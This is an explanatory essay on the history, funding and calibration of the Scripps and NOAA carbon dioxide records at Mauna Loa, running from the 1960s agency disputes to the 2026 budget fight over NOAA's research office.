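Ralph Keeling answered the agencies in *Science* in 2008, 50 years after the measurements began. *Scientists mark 50th Anniversary of the Keeling Curve* (Butler, 2008) quotes his complaint about a "prejudice against science that is not directly aimed at hypothesis testing". His practical argument, which he and Sundquist developed a year later, was that every long series contains biases that nobody knows about yet. In his words, "Finding and correcting for the inevitable systematic biases is a job for scientists", and they need to understand both the instrument and the planet. Since nobody can know in advance where the next error lies, the agencies cannot assume that any part of the work can do without such scientists.

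Taking a flask sample of air at the South Pole was very routine work. Keeling instructed the sampler to wait for a wind of at least 5 knots, follow a set sequence of breaths, walk ten steps into the wind and fill the flask without exhaling. But Sundquist and Keeling report that when the Scripps group compared the flasks with the continuous analyzer, the results differed. The group traced the error to the grease on the stopcocks, which reacted in the long Antarctic sunlight while the flasks waited to be shipped home. It changed how it stored the flasks shortly before the program lost its South Pole analyzer and had to rely on the flasks.

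Somebody who only followed the instructions would have sent home bad data year after year. Finding the fault required running two methods, noticing that they disagreed, and caring enough to ask why. The same holds for the repeated comparisons of reference gases. Each comparison is dull, but together those of 1959 to 1974 showed that the longer-lasting gases had drifted by only about 0.06 ppm, while carbon dioxide in the air had changed by more than 10 ppm. In the early 1970s, while NSF was deciding how much of the program was routine, tests on different analyzers exposed a much larger error that forced Keeling to correct the whole series.

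Ralph Keeling is right about the responsibility for a record, but not every hour of work on it is research. Charles David Keeling left the analyzer on the mountain to John Chin, and had one member of each year's South Pole party take the samples there after two days' training. A funder could sensibly ask NOAA to pay for Chin's job and the electricity while NSF paid for the scientists who checked the results. The arrangement at the observatory after 1973 was close to this. But NSF could not sensibly label half of the program routine and assume that half would keep running on its own.

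Sundquist and Keeling also argue that the Earth is full of surprises, so a series may turn up something new at any time. They cite the British Antarctic Survey, which began measuring ozone during the International Geophysical Year and found the ozone hole nearly 30 years later. The Mauna Loa record has a smaller example from the years of the dispute. In 1975 researchers looked for changes in the size of the seasonal swing in carbon dioxide, and Keeling wrote in 1978 that the pattern was still too regular to show any. By 1985 his group had reported that the swing was growing in the northern hemisphere, and they later linked this to warmer land.

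The argument from surprise is a weak guide for spending, however. It applies to any series, and people don't cite the ones that produced nothing surprising in 30 years. It would not help a funder with money for three records and requests for ten decide which to choose. The seasonal result also shows only that somebody had to keep measuring, and a careful government program could have produced it as easily as Scripps did.

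### Could government scientists have done it?

In a 1966 letter, Machta contrasted creative scientists with the people who would take over measuring the long-term rise in carbon dioxide. Sundquist and Ralph Keeling call that a false dichotomy. If they are right, creative scientists can also do long-term measurement, and an agency with a public mission can employ them.

The Weather Bureau already did its own research. Its scientist Syukuro Manabe did most of the work on the climate models in the 1965 report, and in one of them the carbon dioxide already in the air warmed the middle latitudes by about 10°C. Jack Pales, who ran the observatory for the bureau, was first author of the 1965 paper that described the Mauna Loa measurements in detail. Machta published research on the carbon dioxide record in 1976, when several groups were finding that small variations in the rise correlated with changes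 in the trade winds and sea temperature. The British scientists who found the ozone hole also worked outside universities.

NOAA later hired researchers who were as particular about errors as Keeling was, among them Tans and Thoning. The close match between the two programs' monthly figures is good evidence that an operational agency can do the work. Some of the skill came from Scripps, since Tans had been a postdoctoral fellow there and was a co-author of Keeling's in 1979. If Keeling had stopped when Machta first offered to relieve him, there would be no second Mauna Loa series to check NOAA's against.

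The agencies' plan was therefore feasible in the long run, but they pushed for it too early. A complete handover in 1966, or even when NSF made its ruling, would have given the record to people who had not yet produced a year of it.

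## How did the Scripps program survive plans to merge it into NOAA?

By 1976 one objection to a handover was weakening, because NOAA had two years of its own carbon dioxide measurements at Mauna Loa, in a series it dates from May 1974. Its predecessor had none in 1966. Sundquist and Keeling describe a coordinated effort by program officers at NSF and NOAA, through the 1970s and 1980s, to give NOAA full responsibility for measuring carbon dioxide worldwide. The Scripps program survived that effort largely because the Department of Energy began funding it. DOE attached conditions to its money, however, and in 1995 Charles Keeling's laboratory lost the job of supplying the world's reference gases.

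### A new sponsor

David Slade was a manager in the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had taken over the Atomic Energy Commission's research. According to AIP, he took the greenhouse effect more seriously as a problem for the energy industries than almost any other official. His agency's mandate covered the environmental effects of energy, so he could fund research on the greenhouse effect without presenting it as research on something else. Scientists were also pressing the agency to act. In 1976 Wallace Broecker, who had served with Keeling on the 1965 panel, wrote to its chief urging research on the effects of carbon dioxide.

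In 1977 Slade set up a study group under Alvin Weinberg, a veteran administrator of nuclear research. Weinberg wanted the country to build nuclear plants instead of burning coal, and he became a strong supporter of greenhouse research. Slade then created an Office of Carbon Dioxide Research and recruited scientists around the country to draft its program. They proposed raising the annual budget for greenhouse research more than tenfold, to $20 million or $30 million. A global network for monitoring carbon dioxide would cost about $200,000 of that, or 1% at most.

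Keeling's work fit better in Slade's plan than at NSF, where his repeated measurements competed for funding with other scientists' new ideas. The measurements were a cheap part of a large program, and other researchers in the program needed them to test their models of where the carbon went.

But DOE, which absorbed Slade's agency soon afterwards, was a clumsy sponsor. The new department had no record in climate research and relied on meetings and paperwork; one of Slade's staff complained that carbon dioxide had been "meetinged to death". Slade's budget doubled three times between 1977 and 1980, though according to AIP's history, much of this was money moved from other parts of the government. Keeling still depended on grudging contributions from several agencies. Slade's maneuvers also made him unpopular with administrators in other agencies.

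Meanwhile NOAA's claim to the work grew stronger. A 1978 act of Congress gave it official responsibility by creating a National Climate Program Office there, and NOAA promptly added ten stations to its network for collecting air in flasks. In 1980 the budget of Slade, Keeling's most promising sponsor, stopped growing.

### Two rescues in 1981

At the start of 1981 Keeling appeared to have run out of sponsors. NSF had decided to stop paying for the measurements it called routine. NOAA's officials were tired of his demands and were preparing to monitor carbon dioxide in their own way. According to AIP, these disputes were over "barely $200,000" a year, a tiny part of DOE's research budget of several billion dollars.

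The director of Scripps bypassed the program managers and appealed personally to Edward Frieman, DOE's director of energy research and Slade's superior, who agreed to take on the program. Slade and his colleagues then bargained with NOAA, and Keeling kept control of both the Mauna Loa measurements and the calibration work. AIP's history calls this "horse-trading" but doesn't record what NOAA got in return.

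The same history argues that personal patronage of this kind had almost died out by the 1980s. The 1981 rescue was an exception. It resembled the 1958 rescue, when Hans Suess gave up part of his own grant after writing to Revelle. In both cases a senior person acted on trust when the regular channels had failed. Such an arrangement lasts only as long as the people who made it keep their jobs, and Frieman and Slade soon lost theirs.

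Ronald Reagan became president that January. His energy secretary said global warming was not a real problem. The department's new leaders announced deep cuts in climate research and planned to end DOE's funding of carbon dioxide monitoring. They also removed Slade and forced out Frieman.

Representative Albert Gore organized the opposition. In March 1981 he held a hearing at which Revelle and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider testified, and press coverage continued on and off through the year. The administration partly backed down and kept DOE's monitoring money, but according to AIP's history, the other parts of Slade's program ended permanently.

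AIP attributes the program's survival to publicity that embarrassed the administration. That can't be the whole reason, since the hearing was a defense of climate research in general and only the monitoring survived. The low cost probably helped, because cutting $200,000 would have saved the department almost nothing. Ending a famous series was also easy to criticize in public.

### The price of DOE's support

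DOE's managers had kept the program but did not particularly want it, and they tried to persuade NOAA to take over Keeling's work. By then NOAA was short of money too, because the administration was cutting environmental research at every agency. After months of negotiation, the two agencies reached a compromise in which NOAA would administer some of the activities and DOE would keep paying.

So NOAA's shortage of money helped keep the Scripps program separate. If the merger had gone through in 1980, the whole American effort at Mauna Loa would have depended on NOAA's budget alone during those lean years, and Keeling's work would have competed with NOAA's new stations for money.

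DOE also made its support conditional on what Keeling, in his memoir, called a "mandated convergence" with NOAA. Sundquist and Keeling list this among the department's "occasionally bizarre requirements" but don't give its terms. The phrase implies that the two programs were to merge, presumably into NOAA's, since NOAA ran the observatory and had the larger network. The merger never happened. Keeling accepted NOAA's administration of some activities, but his group kept its own analyzer, calibration scale and published series.

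He also kept the right to look for money elsewhere. In 1982 his group received an unexpected grant from the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body funded by power companies, whose leaders wanted to understand the greenhouse effect better. He occasionally went back to NSF too, despite its 1981 decision. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, supported his case.

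Accounts differ on which agency mattered most. AIP's history calls DOE the chief support for the daily monitoring. Sundquist and Keeling, who compiled the program's funding from Charles Keeling's files, call NSF the most continuous source. Both can be right, because the agency that paid in the most years need not have paid the largest share of the monitoring in the 1980s. The files don't show exactly how much each agency paid, because some paid jointly under undocumented arrangements. Sundquist and Keeling warn that such money may appear under a single agency's name.

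### Who demanded two discoveries a year?

During this period, Charles Keeling was required to make two discoveries a year to keep his funding, a condition that has become a favorite story about the program. Sundquist and Keeling list it with the convergence plan, as a requirement for DOE's support. Morgan and Keeling (2025), in *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve*, attribute it to a program manager at NSF. Both accounts cite Charles Keeling's memoir, and Ralph Keeling co-wrote both, so one of them must have the agency wrong.

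The demand more likely came from NSF than from DOE. Morgan and Keeling attribute it to a particular official, whereas Sundquist and Keeling mention it in half a sentence about DOE's conditions, where they could easily have confused the two agencies' demands. It also fits NSF better, since NSF officials had been asking Keeling for new results for years, while DOE wanted a monitoring program and had less reason to judge it by discoveries. But this argument rests on plausibility, and Sundquist and Keeling, who attribute the demand to DOE, wrote the more scholarly account.

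Whoever made the demand, the program could not have met it. Meeting it from 1976 to 1996 would have required 40 discoveries, and Sundquist and Keeling's survey of the program's science in those years contains about half a dozen main findings. Robert Bacastow, a member of the group, found that the yearly rise in carbon dioxide varied with El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific. The group also showed that the difference in carbon dioxide between the northern and southern hemispheres was growing as fossil fuel emissions accumulated in the north. That result required years of data from several stations, so the group could not have produced it in a single year.

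### Who should prepare the reference gases?

Control of the reference gases mattered because, if two laboratories' gases are inconsistent, scientists can mistake the discrepancy for a real difference between the air at two stations. The WMO therefore names one central laboratory to maintain a common scale. Scripps held that role from 1972 to 1995, according to an NSF grant summary reproduced on Grantome, an online database of research grants.

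NOAA depended on Scripps for calibration. NOAA's *Standard Reference Gases* explains that the agency tied all its gas mixtures to secondary standards, which were compared about every three years with the primary standards in Keeling's laboratory. If NOAA had pushed him aside in 1981, it would have had to find a new basis for its own measurements. That may be one reason that year's bargain left calibration with him, although no account of the negotiations gives this reason.

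There was still a good case for moving the job. Lester Machta had argued in 1965 that supplying gases to a growing number of laboratories would take up Keeling's research time, and the number did grow. Tans and Thoning write that NOAA's laboratory has to calibrate thousands of cylinders, many for other groups around the world. A research team on two- or three-year grants would struggle to promise such a service for decades. If its grant were not renewed, laboratories in other countries would lose their supply.

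The WMO's carbon dioxide experts transferred the responsibility to NOAA in 1995. Zhao and Tans (2006), in *Estimating uncertainty of the WMO mole fraction scale for carbon dioxide*, describe how the two laboratories kept the scale continuous. The new scale was based on 15 cylinders of air containing between 250 and 520 ppm of carbon dioxide. Scripps measured them first, and NOAA then measured them with its own manometer, which it has done again every one to two years. NOAA's *Carbon Dioxide Standards and Reference Gas Calibrations* compares the two laboratories' results and reports good agreement between 300 and 400 ppm, the range that matters for outdoor air. NOAA expected no noticeable shift in the scale.

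The largest thing Keeling gave up in the whole period was an international role that had made his laboratory hard to replace. But Scripps kept its manometer and continued to calibrate its own data, so there were now two absolute scales where there had effectively been one. According to the grant summary on Grantome, the laboratories had not reconciled their standards since the transfer. NSF agreed to pay Scripps to do so, which meant it was again funding calibration, and NOAA paid for its own share of the work.

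### The argument over duplication

The arrangement at Mauna Loa looked wasteful to the agencies because two groups were receiving federal money to measure carbon dioxide in the same air. Nobody was proposing to stop measuring the gas there altogether, so the agencies could present ending the Scripps series as a saving without a loss. The money might also have done more good elsewhere. A second analyzer on Mauna Loa checks a number that NOAA already has, while sampling at a new site for the same sum would cover a part of the world that nobody is measuring.

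Keeling replied that the measurement was important enough to justify "two parallel sets" at one place on Earth. He argued that independent series could check each other and that NOAA's program might one day run into problems. Sundquist and Keeling add that the most experienced people worked at Scripps, and ask why the growth of NOAA's program had to mean the end of the Scripps program.

Keeping both programs added little cost because they shared facilities. NOAA was going to run the building, the power supply and the road anyway, so the government paid extra only for the Scripps instrument and the people in California who looked after its data. The agencies' argument would have been much stronger if Scripps had needed a separate observatory.

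A single program can also check itself, up to a point. Every week, NOAA fills pairs of glass flasks with air at Mauna Loa and compares their measurements with those from its continuous analyzer. Some flasks are filled from the analyzer's intake line. Others are filled on the lava with a battery-powered pump, so that a leak or contamination in the intake line would show up as a difference. Tans and Thoning report average differences of 0.08 ppm for flasks filled from the line and 0.12 ppm for those filled on the lava. However, all the flasks go to NOAA's laboratory in Boulder, and an error in that laboratory's scale would affect both the flask and analyzer measurements. Tans and Thoning call comparison with independent measurements, by other methods or other laboratories, the "ultimate test" of accuracy.

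### How closely do the two series agree?

*Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide at Mauna Loa Observatory* (Komhyr, Harris and colleagues, 1989) contains the first long comparison of NOAA's monthly averages with those of Scripps. It covered 1974 to 1985, and NOAA's scientists later extended it twice.

| Period | Average difference | Scatter (standard deviation) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1985 | 0.15 ppm | 0.18 ppm, monthly differences | Komhyr and colleagues |
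| 1974–2004 | 0.04 ppm | 0.12 ppm, annual differences | Tans and Thoning, earlier version |
| 1974–2019 | 0.07 ppm | not given | Tans and Thoning, 2020 version |

These numbers are very small compared with the total rise. Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa rose from 313 ppm in March 1958 to 427.6 ppm in May 2025, an average of about 1.7 ppm a year, so a difference of 0.07 ppm equals roughly two weeks of growth.

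The early offset of 0.15 ppm was nevertheless probably real. If each month were independent, chance would leave an uncertainty of only about 0.015 ppm in the average, given about 140 months of data and a scatter of 0.18 ppm. Calibration errors tend to last longer than a month, but even if each one lasted a year, leaving only 12 independent values, the uncertainty would be about 0.05 ppm, a third of the offset.

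The agreement in the early years is also weak evidence that the absolute values are right. NOAA's calibration depended on Keeling's until 1995, so a fault in his primary standards could have affected both series without causing a difference between them. NOAA still reports its measurements from before about 1980 on the Scripps scale. For those years, the comparison mainly tests the analyzers, the handling of the air and the choice of hours.

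### Has either program caught an error in the other?

The 0.15 ppm offset between the Scripps and NOAA measurements at Mauna Loa showed that something was slightly wrong, but not which program was at fault. Komhyr and colleagues searched NOAA's measurements, calibration and data processing for the cause and found "no unusual errors".

In the spring of 1999, Scripps used its manometer to measure the CO2 in eight of NOAA's 15 primary cylinders of reference gas. In *Manometric Analyses of NOAA Primary CO2 Reference Gas Standards at SIO*, Guenther and Keeling (2000) excluded one cylinder because repeated measurements of it disagreed. For the other seven, the Scripps values averaged 0.17 ppm lower than NOAA's.

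They suspected their own apparatus, particularly the small chamber that holds the carbon dioxide after it is separated from the air. Scripps had set the chamber's volume at 3.7927 cubic centimetres by assuming that its reference gases had not drifted, but a direct measurement a few months earlier had given 3.7953. The calculated concentration rises in proportion to the volume, so using the direct figure, which is 0.07% larger, adds about 0.25 ppm at 370 ppm. This put the Scripps values 0.08 ppm above NOAA's instead of 0.17 ppm below.

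Scripps already knew that its two figures for the volume conflicted, but the comparison supplied outside evidence. Guenther and Keeling worked backwards from NOAA's values and got a volume of 3.7944, between the other two. They called their results provisional. Scripps later revised its estimates of the manometer's volumes, which changed its post-1974 data, typically by 0.1 to 0.2 ppm or less.

NOAA's manometer had faults as well. The laboratory had used a slightly wrong correction for the way carbon dioxide departs from an ideal gas, and a little of the gas was being lost to materials inside the apparatus. When NOAA corrected both and extended its measurements, its scale rose by 0.18 ppm at 400 ppm. That was more than twice the laboratory's own earlier estimate of the uncertainty of its primary standards, which Zhao and Tans had put at 0.069 ppm, and is a good reason not to rely on one laboratory's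 estimate of its own error.

A mistake at Scripps shows that an error can last for decades even when a second series exists. The program's software applied a small correction to the Mauna Loa data, originally based on differences between flasks and the continuous analyzer. From 1984 the software subtracted about 0.128 ppm, but in September 1987 it began adding 0.12 ppm, apparently because a programmer had entered the wrong sign. Walker and Keeling (2021), in *Special considerations for updating the primary in situ Mauna Loa record*, removed the correction more than 33 years later. They confirmed the fault by rerunning the old code and do not mention NOAA's data. They also corrected the assigned value of a calibration cylinder, which had made readings since April 2015 about 0.15 ppm too high.

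NOAA was measuring alongside Scripps throughout those years. The sign error was a step of about 0.25 ppm, twice the usual scatter in the annual differences, so a careful reader of the comparison might have noticed it. An average over several decades would not reveal it, because positive and negative differences partly cancel. Tans and Thoning's figure of 0.07 ppm dates from September 2020, when the Scripps data still contained the error.

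Keeling's first argument for two programs therefore holds in a weaker form than he gave it. Comparing the programs has been an inefficient way to find faults of a tenth or two of a ppm. But it has been able to rule out large ones, at least since 1995, because an error of 1 ppm in either program would have stood out within months. That is far more accuracy than anyone needs just to tell whether carbon dioxide is rising. Scientists who use the small differences between stations to work out how much carbon the oceans and forests absorb have more reason to pay for the second check.

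His second argument, that NOAA might fail, did not depend on catching errors. But running two programs on one mountain protects against only some failures. Scripps could carry on with its own analyzer and calibration laboratory if NOAA's broke or closed. If NOAA closed the observatory, though, both series at Mauna Loa would lose their building and the staff who tend them. Morgan and Keeling warn that cuts at NOAA now put both programs at risk.

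## Who has paid for the record since 2010, and is it secure?

In 2010 the Scripps CO2 program lost about half of its budget when NSF stopped paying for the measurements. Grants from DOE, a gift from a wealthy couple and new money from NSF kept it going, and by 2015 Ralph Keeling considered it fairly safe for a few years. Since 2025 the main danger has been to NOAA, which gives the program an annual grant and runs the observatory. The Trump administration has twice asked Congress to stop funding NOAA's research office and the observatory. Congress refused the first time. By mid-November 2026 bills in both chambers would have continued the funding, but neither had become law.

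### Half the budget

Until 2010 Keeling received about $700,000 a year from NSF and DOE together for the carbon dioxide program. After NSF stopped contributing, he cut staff and managed on about $350,000, according to Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*, a reprint of a *Nature* report from November 2013. The drop suggests that NSF had been paying about half.

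The reduced sum was small even for this program. The "barely $200,000" a year that agencies had argued over in 1981 equals about $500,000 in 2013 dollars. The two figures may not cover exactly the same work, but Keeling was apparently running a longer record on less money.

NSF still funded some of the work. Grantome lists a grant of $679,179 to Scripps that ran from October 2010 to March 2016, an average of about $123,000 a year. It paid to recover old data. The program had measured flasks of air from surveys by ship, by aircraft and on land between the 1950s and the 1980s, but the carbon dioxide data were not in a form that scientists could readily analyze. Weather observations that might help to interpret them survived on handwritten log sheets, paper charts, magnetic tapes and punch cards, and the senior staff who understood these records were within a few years of the end of their careers.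 The grant also covered corrections for the slow deformation of the manometer's glass vessels.

NSF stopped paying for new readings in about the same year that it began paying to recover old ones. Research grants suit a recovery project better than an ongoing measurement because the project has an end date and a finished product. The grant's summary adds that the work would "further sustain elements" of the program, and some of the money probably went to people who also maintained the measurements. If so, the program lost less than the halved budget suggests, unless Keeling had already counted this grant in his $350,000.

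No other agency stepped in. Keeling told Chemistry World that any of them could easily regard a global record as "someone else's problem". NOAA was the closest match, but its Global Monitoring Division had lost 12% of its budget since 2011 and had shut down monitoring at ten sites. Jim Butler, the division's director, said NOAA could not simply absorb the Scripps carbon dioxide stations, because the two networks were valuable for being independent. NOAA officials had wanted to take over Keeling's father's work in the 1970s. By 2013 Butler agreed with the Keelings that the networks should stay separate, but he had no money to help with that.

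### Donations, a company and the Schmidts

Scripps launched a public appeal in July 2013 and asked for donations on Twitter that autumn. Keeling called it "more a fishing expedition than anything". He posted a letter on the program's website on Christmas Eve. He told Chemistry World that he was about $400,000 short for 2014.

The appeal raised about $20,000, or 5% of that shortfall, which was enough to run the program for three weeks even on the reduced budget. But the money arrived when Keeling had little other funding, and he used it to keep staff on the payroll in early 2014. Brian Hoskins, who headed a climate institute at Imperial College London, doubted that public donations could be a lasting solution, though he thought they might encourage a foundation to come forward.

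Earth Networks, an atmospheric-monitoring company in Maryland, had already reduced the program's costs by installing a sensor for Keeling at Mauna Loa. In 2011 it had announced a worldwide network of 100 greenhouse gas stations, planned with Scripps. Two years later it was running 25, and its president said it had no significant customers. Federal regulation of emissions would have given companies and governments more reason to buy such data, but by 2013 it looked less likely. The program could count on the saving only as long as Earth Networks was willing to stay in the business despite weak demand.

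In September 2014 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy gave the program $500,000 over five years, or $100,000 a year. That was one-seventh of its annual budget before 2010 and less than a third of the reduced one. Scientific American's *"Keeling Curve" CO2-Monitoring Project Draws a Decent Donation*, also a reprint from *Nature*, reports that Scripps would use the grant to measure carbon isotopes in air samples that had been waiting for years. These isotopes help to show how much of the carbon dioxide came from human activity. The gift helped the budget, but it could not have replaced the federal grants.

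Those grants had returned by June 2015. Keeling named the Schmidts, DOE and NSF as the carbon dioxide program's three significant funding sources in a statement reposted in *Note to the Observent* (Rabett, 2015), on a blog that had asked its readers to donate. He described the program's funding as "relatively secure" for "the next few years". The publicity may have helped, as Hoskins had hoped, but neither the Schmidts nor the agencies have said so publicly.

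### The oxygen record

The same crisis nearly ended a second Scripps series, the measurements of atmospheric oxygen that Keeling had been making since 1989. NOAA had no equivalent. Burning fossil fuels uses up oxygen, so the amount in the air falls. The size of the fall helps scientists work out where the carbon dioxide goes, because plants release oxygen when they take up carbon dioxide, while seawater absorbs it without releasing oxygen.

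As a simplified example, suppose that burning uses one molecule of oxygen for each molecule of carbon dioxide it produces, and that plants give back one for each they absorb. People emit 100 units of carbon dioxide, and the amount in the air rises by 50. Plants and the ocean absorbed the other 50, but carbon dioxide measurements alone cannot show how much each absorbed. If oxygen has fallen by 75 units instead of 100, plants must have returned 25, so they absorbed 25 units of carbon dioxide and the ocean absorbed the remaining 25. The actual calculation uses measured ratios instead of one-for-one exchange and corrects for oxygen that escapes from the warming ocean. The results are close to the example, with the ocean and plants each absorbing about a quarter of emissions.

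NSF and NOAA had paid for the oxygen record for more than two decades. NSF stopped in 2009, a year before it stopped paying for the carbon dioxide measurements, and NOAA's grant was due to run out in January 2014. Keeling said that NSF's polar division had assured him of about $350,000, but NSF would not confirm this. At the end of 2013 he still had no new grant, and he warned that he might have to end the oxygen record within months to save the carbon dioxide one.

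NOAA then gave the oxygen program about $400,000, and Butler said the agency intended to continue. That was close to the shortfall Keeling had announced for 2014, which suggests that much of the shortfall was in the oxygen program. The Keeling Curve's fame made it easier to defend in public, but NOAA could more easily justify paying for the oxygen record because it was already making its own carbon dioxide measurements at Mauna Loa.

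### What the program gets from NOAA

By 2025 the Scripps program depended on NOAA for its carbon dioxide measurements as well. Morgan and Keeling describe an annual grant and in-kind support. NOAA's staff take samples for Scripps, maintain buildings at remote stations and run the Mauna Loa Observatory. Morgan and Keeling do not put a price on this help, so the cost of replacing it cannot be calculated from their account.

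Both the grant and the in-kind support would be hard to replace. Another agency or a donor could take over the grant, as the Schmidts partly did in 2014, but replacing the in-kind support would require finding someone with access to a station on a volcano, a power supply and staff who could reach the station in all seasons.

Morgan and Keeling expected that closing NOAA's research office would probably stop them from keeping the curve up to date. They work on the program and were writing to defend it, but their prediction fits what happened in 1964. The analyzer stopped that year because the Weather Bureau had withdrawn its staff, even though NSF was still giving grants.

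They also explain why a replacement sponsor would be hard to find. Governments tend to organize environmental programs by region or subject, such as the Arctic, rivers or forests, and few accept responsibility for the planet as a whole. Skilled people are scarce too. By their estimate, fewer than 30 researchers in the world make sustained measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide.

### The eruption of 2022

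Mauna Loa began to erupt on 27 November 2022, for the first time since 1984. Lava crossed the observatory's access road and cut its power line, and by 29 November the measurements there had stopped. The building survived, but NOAA and Scripps both lost the use of it at the same time, so having two analyzers there did not keep the measurements going.

The two programs moved to Maunakea, the next volcano to the north, where the University of Hawaii has a telescope near the summit. The telescope is about 34 kilometres from the observatory and roughly 800 metres higher. The programs were measuring again within weeks. NOAA's figures from December 2022 until early July 2023 come from Maunakea, after which NOAA returned to Mauna Loa readings.

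Maunakea was a reasonable substitute because, like Mauna Loa, it is high, mostly bare near the top and surrounded by ocean. But the programs had to switch without first measuring at both sites at the same time, which is the usual way to find out whether one gives slightly higher readings than the other.

The interruption was short because the organizations were intact. NOAA still had its staff in Hawaii, its laboratory in Colorado and its reference gases, and needed only a room with electricity on another mountain. If a budget cut closed NOAA's monitoring laboratory, the buildings might remain, but the people who found a substitute site in 2022 would be gone.

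### The request for fiscal 2026

The president proposes a budget each year, but only Congress can appropriate the money. NOAA's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) contains the administration's request for October 2025 to September 2026. NOAA asked for $4.5 billion in total and proposed to eliminate its Office of Oceanic and Atmospheric Research, which runs its research laboratories. Some of the office's work, including ocean observations and tornado research, would have moved to other branches, but NOAA listed the climate laboratories under terminations.

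The request proposed closing the Global Monitoring Laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, which produces NOAA's carbon dioxide data, according to a passage quoted in Balanced Weather's *BalancedWx Special*. It also proposed closing the laboratory's observatory on Mauna Loa, its office in nearby Hilo, and its stations in Alaska, in American Samoa and at the South Pole. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that NOAA would also stop supporting climate research grants under the proposal, which would presumably have ended the grant to Scripps.

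NOAA justified the request as a return to "core operational needs", mainly weather forecasts, warnings and navigation. It also wanted to end activities that "do not warrant a Federal role". In Axios' *New NOAA document spells out further deep Trump cuts* (2025), its communications director, Kim Doster, described the budget as cutting through "bureaucratic bloat and politically driven programs".

The argument about core needs resembles the Weather Bureau's in 1963, when it dropped research that did not help with forecasting. The argument has some merit, because a forecaster does not need this month's carbon dioxide level to predict a storm. It would be stronger if another organization were ready to do the monitoring. The government could reasonably decide that the work belongs in a different agency, as NSF argued in the 1970s, but it would need to fund that agency before closing the laboratory.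 The complaint about political programs is harder to apply to the measurements themselves, because NOAA publishes its readings with the reasons for excluding any hour, and Scripps independently obtains nearly the same monthly averages.

Some people who reject mainstream views on climate agree that the government should keep measuring. William Happer, a physicist who argues that more carbon dioxide is good for the world, was a leading candidate for science adviser in Trump's first term. According to Revkin's *A Vital Challenge*, Happer said in 2025 that he still favored federal support for well-calibrated measurements of the atmosphere and hoped they would continue indefinitely. In 2017, he had said that such support is hard to get because members of Congress look at a long record and ask, "Aren't you finished yet?"

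Scientists objected that closure would damage much more than the Mauna Loa record. Keeling called NOAA's network "the backbone of the global effort to track greenhouse gases", and Rick Spinrad, a former head of NOAA, described the Boulder laboratory as the "gold standard" for calibration, according to Mongabay. In Australia, Sen Gupta, Meissner and Raupach (2025) argued in *Mauna Loa Observatory captured the reality of climate change* that scientists expect oceans and plants to absorb a smaller share of emissions as the planet warms, and that only continuous, precise monitoring would show when this happens. Governments would also need this monitoring to check whether their climate policies were working.

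The Australian scientists wrote as if Trump had already decided to defund the observatory, although Congress had not yet voted. They also mentioned a partial substitute, the station at Cape Grim in Tasmania, where Australia has measured carbon dioxide since 1976. Its measurements would still show that the gas was rising if Mauna Loa closed. Closing the Boulder laboratory would probably do wider damage, because laboratories in many countries use its reference gases, and Cape Grim's measurements cannot replace them.

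### What Congress did

Congress rejected the elimination. The House passed the spending bill on 8 January 2026 and the Senate on 15 January, according to Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026), and the president signed it later that month. NOAA received about $6.17 billion, roughly the same as in 2025.

The research office survived with less money. The House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) gives the office's funding as $738 million in fiscal 2024 and $649 million in fiscal 2026, a fall of 12%. Before the Senate voted, Freedman (2026) had reported $634 million in *Trump wants to slash funding for federal climate and weather research*. At least part of the fall came from Congress moving some of the office's programs to the National Weather Service. The total covers ten laboratories and many university partnerships,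 so it does not show how much money reached Mauna Loa.

The administration repeated the proposal for fiscal 2027.

| Fiscal year | Request for the research office | Response of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0 | $649 million, in a law signed in January 2026 |
| 2027 | $0 | House committee bill: 2% less than in 2026. Senate draft: about level. No law by mid-November 2026 |

NOAA again proposed to bring research closer to its operations and to focus on public safety. The White House said more bluntly, in a budget outline quoted in SeafoodSource's *Trump proposes USD 1.6 billion cut to NOAA*, that it was ending "Green New Scam programs" at the agency.

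Neil Jacobs, the head of NOAA, defended the request before a House subcommittee in April 2026. He said that NOAA would move much of its internal research to other offices, and that the cuts would fall on "extramural research", which is done outside the agency. AIP also reports him as saying that NOAA would not necessarily abandon any area of research, but the same report describes a proposal that would remove all funding for the climate, weather and ocean laboratories. Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing* lists Mauna Loa among the sites that would lose their funding.

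Even if Jacobs was right about NOAA's internal research, the Scripps program would be in trouble, because a grant to a university funds research outside the agency. His written statement in *The President's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Jacobs, 2026) covers ships, satellites, radar, seafood and seabed minerals. It does not mention carbon dioxide or the plan to eliminate the research office, so it does not settle what would happen to the observatory.

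The House Appropriations Committee kept the office in its bill and told NOAA not to close or merge its laboratories (Congressional Research Service, *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations*, 2026). Some members objected that the bill would still give the climate laboratories less than in 2026. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that also kept the office and funded most of its programs at the same level or slightly higher (Gerard, *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents to fund federal weather*, 2026). The full Senate had not yet voted on the draft, and the two chambers still had to agree, although the fiscal year had begun on 1 October.

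Much of the resistance in Congress was about weather. At the April hearing, Brian Babin, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, worried about grants for flood warnings, after floods in Texas had killed 135 people in July 2025. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, summed up the message of the 2026 bill as "Don't cut these forecasters." The carbon dioxide measurements benefit from sharing an office with tornado and hurricane research, which members of both parties want to protect. That protection could weaken if Congress moves more of the weather research elsewhere, as it began to do in 2026.

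### What has been cut so far

*Atmospheric carbon dioxide hits record 431 ppm* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes both programs as still collecting data at Mauna Loa, where NOAA reported a record average of about 431 ppm for April 2026. As of the latest accounts, from November 2026, the observatory's closure was still a proposal.

However, NOAA's staff fell by about 10%, from the equivalent of more than 12,200 full-time employees in fiscal 2024 to just over 11,000 in fiscal 2026. The Congressional Research Service, which reports these figures, calls the effects of the decline unclear. The figures cover the whole agency and do not show how many people the observatory lost.

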